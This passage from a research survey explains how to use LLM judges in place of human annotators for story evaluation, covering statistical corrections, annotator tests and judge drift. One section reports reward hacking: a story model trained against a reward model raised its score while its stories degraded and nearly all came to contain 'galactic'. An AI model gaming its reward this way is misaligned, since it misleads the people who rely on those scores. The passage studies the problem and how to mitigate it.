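(1/*n*) × [Var(human) − 2*w* Cov(human, judge) + *w*² Var(judge)]

The gain is easiest to work out when outcomes are balanced, meaning that people and the judge each give A half the pairs. Both variances are then ¼. If the judge's accuracy is *a*, both choose A in a share *a*/2 of pairs, so the covariance is *a*/2 − ¼ and the correlation ρ is 2*a* − 1. The variance becomes

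(1 − 2*w*ρ + *w*²) / 4*n*

This variance is smallest at *w* = ρ, where it equals (1 − ρ²)/(4*n*). The human sample alone has a variance of 1/(4*n*), so combining *n* human labels with the judge's scores gives the same variance as *n*/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. For a judge that is 73% accurate, ρ is 0.46, so 1,000 human labels combined with its scores are equivalent to 1,000/0.788, or about 1,270, human labels alone. At 90% accuracy, ρ is 0.8 and the equivalent is about 2,780.

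| Judge's accuracy | Correlation with people | 1,000 human labels are worth, plain correction | 1,000 human labels are worth, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 625 | 1,040 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 926 | 1,270 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1,250 | 1,560 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2,500 | 2,780 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5,000 | 5,260 |

The unweighted correction helps only if the judge is more than 75% accurate. Below that, a researcher would do better to ignore the judge.

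A judge's bias matters little once it has been measured. Its usefulness depends on how closely its verdicts follow people's choices from one pair to the next. In the example where people prefer A 60% of the time, the judge biased towards B makes 1,000 labels as informative as about 1,320, compared with about 1,260 for the even-handed judge.

### Why the savings are usually modest

Chaganty and colleagues developed an equivalent method for older metrics and proved that no unbiased estimate can do better in the worst case with the same information. They tested it on 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, and it reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%.

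The metrics were weak, but they were only half of the problem. The other half was disagreement among annotators. The number of judgements falls by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is now the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many annotators, and γ is the variance among annotators judging the same text, divided by the variance among the texts themselves. With a perfect metric, ρ is 1 and the factor is (1 + γ)/γ. For ratings of overall summary quality γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could only have halved the work.

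The limit is tighter for stories. In a balanced comparison with a kappa of 0.2, which is typical of the story studies described earlier, roughly a fifth of the variance in votes comes from the items and four fifths from the annotators, so γ is 4. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of readers would prefer each text would make 1,000 single votes only as informative as 1,250 votes without the judge, because one reader's vote is so hard to predict.

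Asking annotators a better question can therefore save as much as improving the metric. When Chaganty and colleagues asked workers to edit each summary to a good standard and measured how much they changed, γ fell to 0.36. But each edit cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, and the amount of editing a text needs is not quite the same as its quality.

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much an automatic judge can help when it is no better than the system it evaluates, which is common with new systems. The theorem covers yes-or-no scores, human labels on a random sample, and estimates that are right on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. Under these conditions ρ² can't exceed ½, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many verdicts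 it gives.

In a pairwise study, a system "succeeds" when it wins a comparison. The theorem therefore applies when a system wins 80% of its comparisons and the judge agrees with people on 75% of them. Agreement is a poor measure of a judge in such a lopsided contest, because a judge that always chose the stronger system would agree with people 80% of the time and save no labels. In an even contest, the system wins only 50% of its comparisons, so the theorem doesn't apply to any judge that agrees with people more than half the time. This is why the 2,780 in the table doesn't contradict the theorem.

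The limit is also higher if the judge is better than the system. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can at most quadruple the value of the labels. In practice, Dorner and colleagues found smaller gains. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' answers, the best possible factor came close to two for some systems but never reached it. On MMLU, when each judge's answers served as the answer key, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time assessed a much weaker one.

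The same mathematics applies to any cheap substitute. For example, crowd workers could rate thousands of stories while English teachers rate a few hundred of them, and researchers could then use the teachers' ratings to correct the crowd workers' average.

Other corrections provide more information but make stronger assumptions. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a judge's score as a rescaled human preference plus the effects of listed features, such as length or sentiment. A small human sample is enough to estimate each effect and test whether it is real. This can improve individual verdicts as well as the average, but it could miss a bias towards an unlisted feature. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest form of this correction, the true share in the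 example is (0.45 − 0.15)/(0.65 + 0.85 − 1), or 60%. The error rates have to be right for the systems being compared, though, and a judge may misread one system's jokes more often than another's.

Many platforms show people whichever pairs seem most useful at the time, rather than choosing pairs at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to votes gathered this way and to whole rankings. Its experiments with synthetic data show substantial savings.

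### Testing a judge against an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether an LLM judge is good enough to replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that annotator and the judge agree with the rest. Suppose three annotators vote A, A and B on an item, and the judge chooses A. With the third annotator left out, the judge does better, because the other two both chose A. With the first left out, the other two are split, so the judge and the first annotator each agree with one of them, and both get a success. The researcher calculates how often the judge does at least as well as the left-out annotator and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge, then tests whether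 the judge's figure is significantly higher than the annotator's figure minus an allowance, ε. The judge passes if this holds for at least half the annotators, after a correction for multiple tests.

The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. These allowances are generous. At 0.2, given enough items, a judge can pass even if it does at least as well as the expert on only 70% of items while the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough given its lower cost, which may be all a study needs.

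Six models from 2024 or earlier were tested on ten datasets. None passed on the expert comparisons of MT-Bench, where the best, GPT-4o, matched the majority on 68% of items. But most of those items had only two annotators, so setting one aside usually left a single person to compare against. A judge can fail such a noisy test without being worse than the experts.

Passing a test on one criterion doesn't show that a judge is reliable on another. When Calderon and colleagues tested models separately on the four criteria in SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. On all four together, two models passed when the prompt included four examples of human ratings, and none passed without them.

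This test has two limitations for a study of novelty. If annotators hardly agree with one another, nobody can agree well with "the rest", so the judge will probably fail even if it is good. Calderon and colleagues see this as useful, since it may expose an unclear question or unsuitable annotators. More seriously, the test measures agreement item by item, so it can't distinguish between the two judges at the start of this section, one of which named the wrong winner.

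A high correlation with human scores is even weaker evidence that an automatic judge can replace people. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 automatic judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The average kappa between human raters in that study was 0.80, far above anything reported for stories.

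### When the score becomes the target

An automatic score that passes every test can still stop working once somebody trains a system to raise it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen 3.5 model to write stories that *LitBench*'s Llama reward model would score highly. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the Qwen model's score on a separate creative writing benchmark rose to 58.9, then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

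A reader comparing two stories at a time might not notice this fault, because it appears only across many stories. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) similarly argues that win rates from judge models can improve while a system comes to rely on a few successful templates. The paper therefore also measures whether features such as an ominous tone are as common in the system's stories as in human ones.

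As a remedy, Baldo and colleagues also had another language model read a sample of the new stories every five steps and look for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. The training then penalised those habits. The final reward was lower than before (10.9 against 12.2), but the benchmark result was higher, at 60.5.

The benchmark is also automatic, so this experiment doesn't show what readers would have preferred. It is hard to find a recent experiment in which the score rose but measured human preference did not. The clearest case comes from the summarisation contests of the 2000s. According to Chaganty and colleagues, researchers tuned their systems to ROUGE until the scores were indistinguishable from those of human summaries, but human judges saw hardly any improvement.

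Two experiments from 2025 had better results. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a model on feedback from a simulated audience, and real people then preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on pairs of responses that people had rated for creativity, giving more weight to pairs in which the higher-rated response scored highly for novelty, diversity and surprise. In blind comparisons of overall creativity, the version that used all three scores beat four alternatives, including GPT-4o and the same model trained without the scores. A version that also used a quality score did slightly worse.

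Their novelty formula is essentially the one that had no clear relationship with experts' ratings of short stories. It may have done better here because people had already chosen the winner of every training pair, so the formula only determined how much each pair counted. The human evidence is limited, however, because the study collected only 320 comparisons on one task with four prompts, or about 16 for each pairing of the five versions with the four alternatives.

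These results are consistent with the galactic stories, which also came from a model that improved at first. The danger seems to grow with the amount of optimisation. Xia and colleagues used a milder form of optimisation, picking the best of several drafts with a reward model, and found that the model generally chose better stories. Even so, a score that has helped to train a system or select its output shouldn't also be used to judge whether that system is better than its rivals.

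### What to check before dropping the annotators

Several annotators should first judge the same random sample of output pairs from the systems being compared, using the criterion of interest. If they barely agree about novelty, the researcher should find out why before testing any automatic judge. If they agree reasonably well, the researcher can run the alternative annotator test on the automatic judge, separately for novelty, relevance and consistency.

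This test does not compare win rates, so the researcher next compares the judge's win rate with the annotators' on the shared items for each pair of systems. With a judge that is 73% accurate, detecting a bias of 15 points, like the one in the example, takes roughly 90 shared items. Detecting a bias of 5 points takes about 840, which is more than the 780 human comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate without a judge. For two closely matched systems, checking the judge therefore takes more human comparisons than comparing the systems directly. With a judge that is 90% accurate, detecting the 5-point bias takes only about 310 items. Dropping the annotators makes sense when the systems are far apart or the judge is much more accurate than 73%.

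Checking only the contradictions that an automatic judge flags can't reveal the ones it misses, so someone should carefully read a few stories in which it flagged none. To check novelty, someone should read twenty continuations by the same system in a row.

These checks have to be repeated when the systems change. Chaganty and colleagues found that metrics trained on human judgements had trouble with systems unlike those they had learned from. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask whether judge models have the same trouble with output from newer systems. A new version of the judge also needs the same checks, as the gap between Haiku and Opus shows. A simpler policy is to keep some annotators and have them judge a fresh random sample in every round. Their answers can be used both to correct the judge's average and to detect when it has begun to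 drift.
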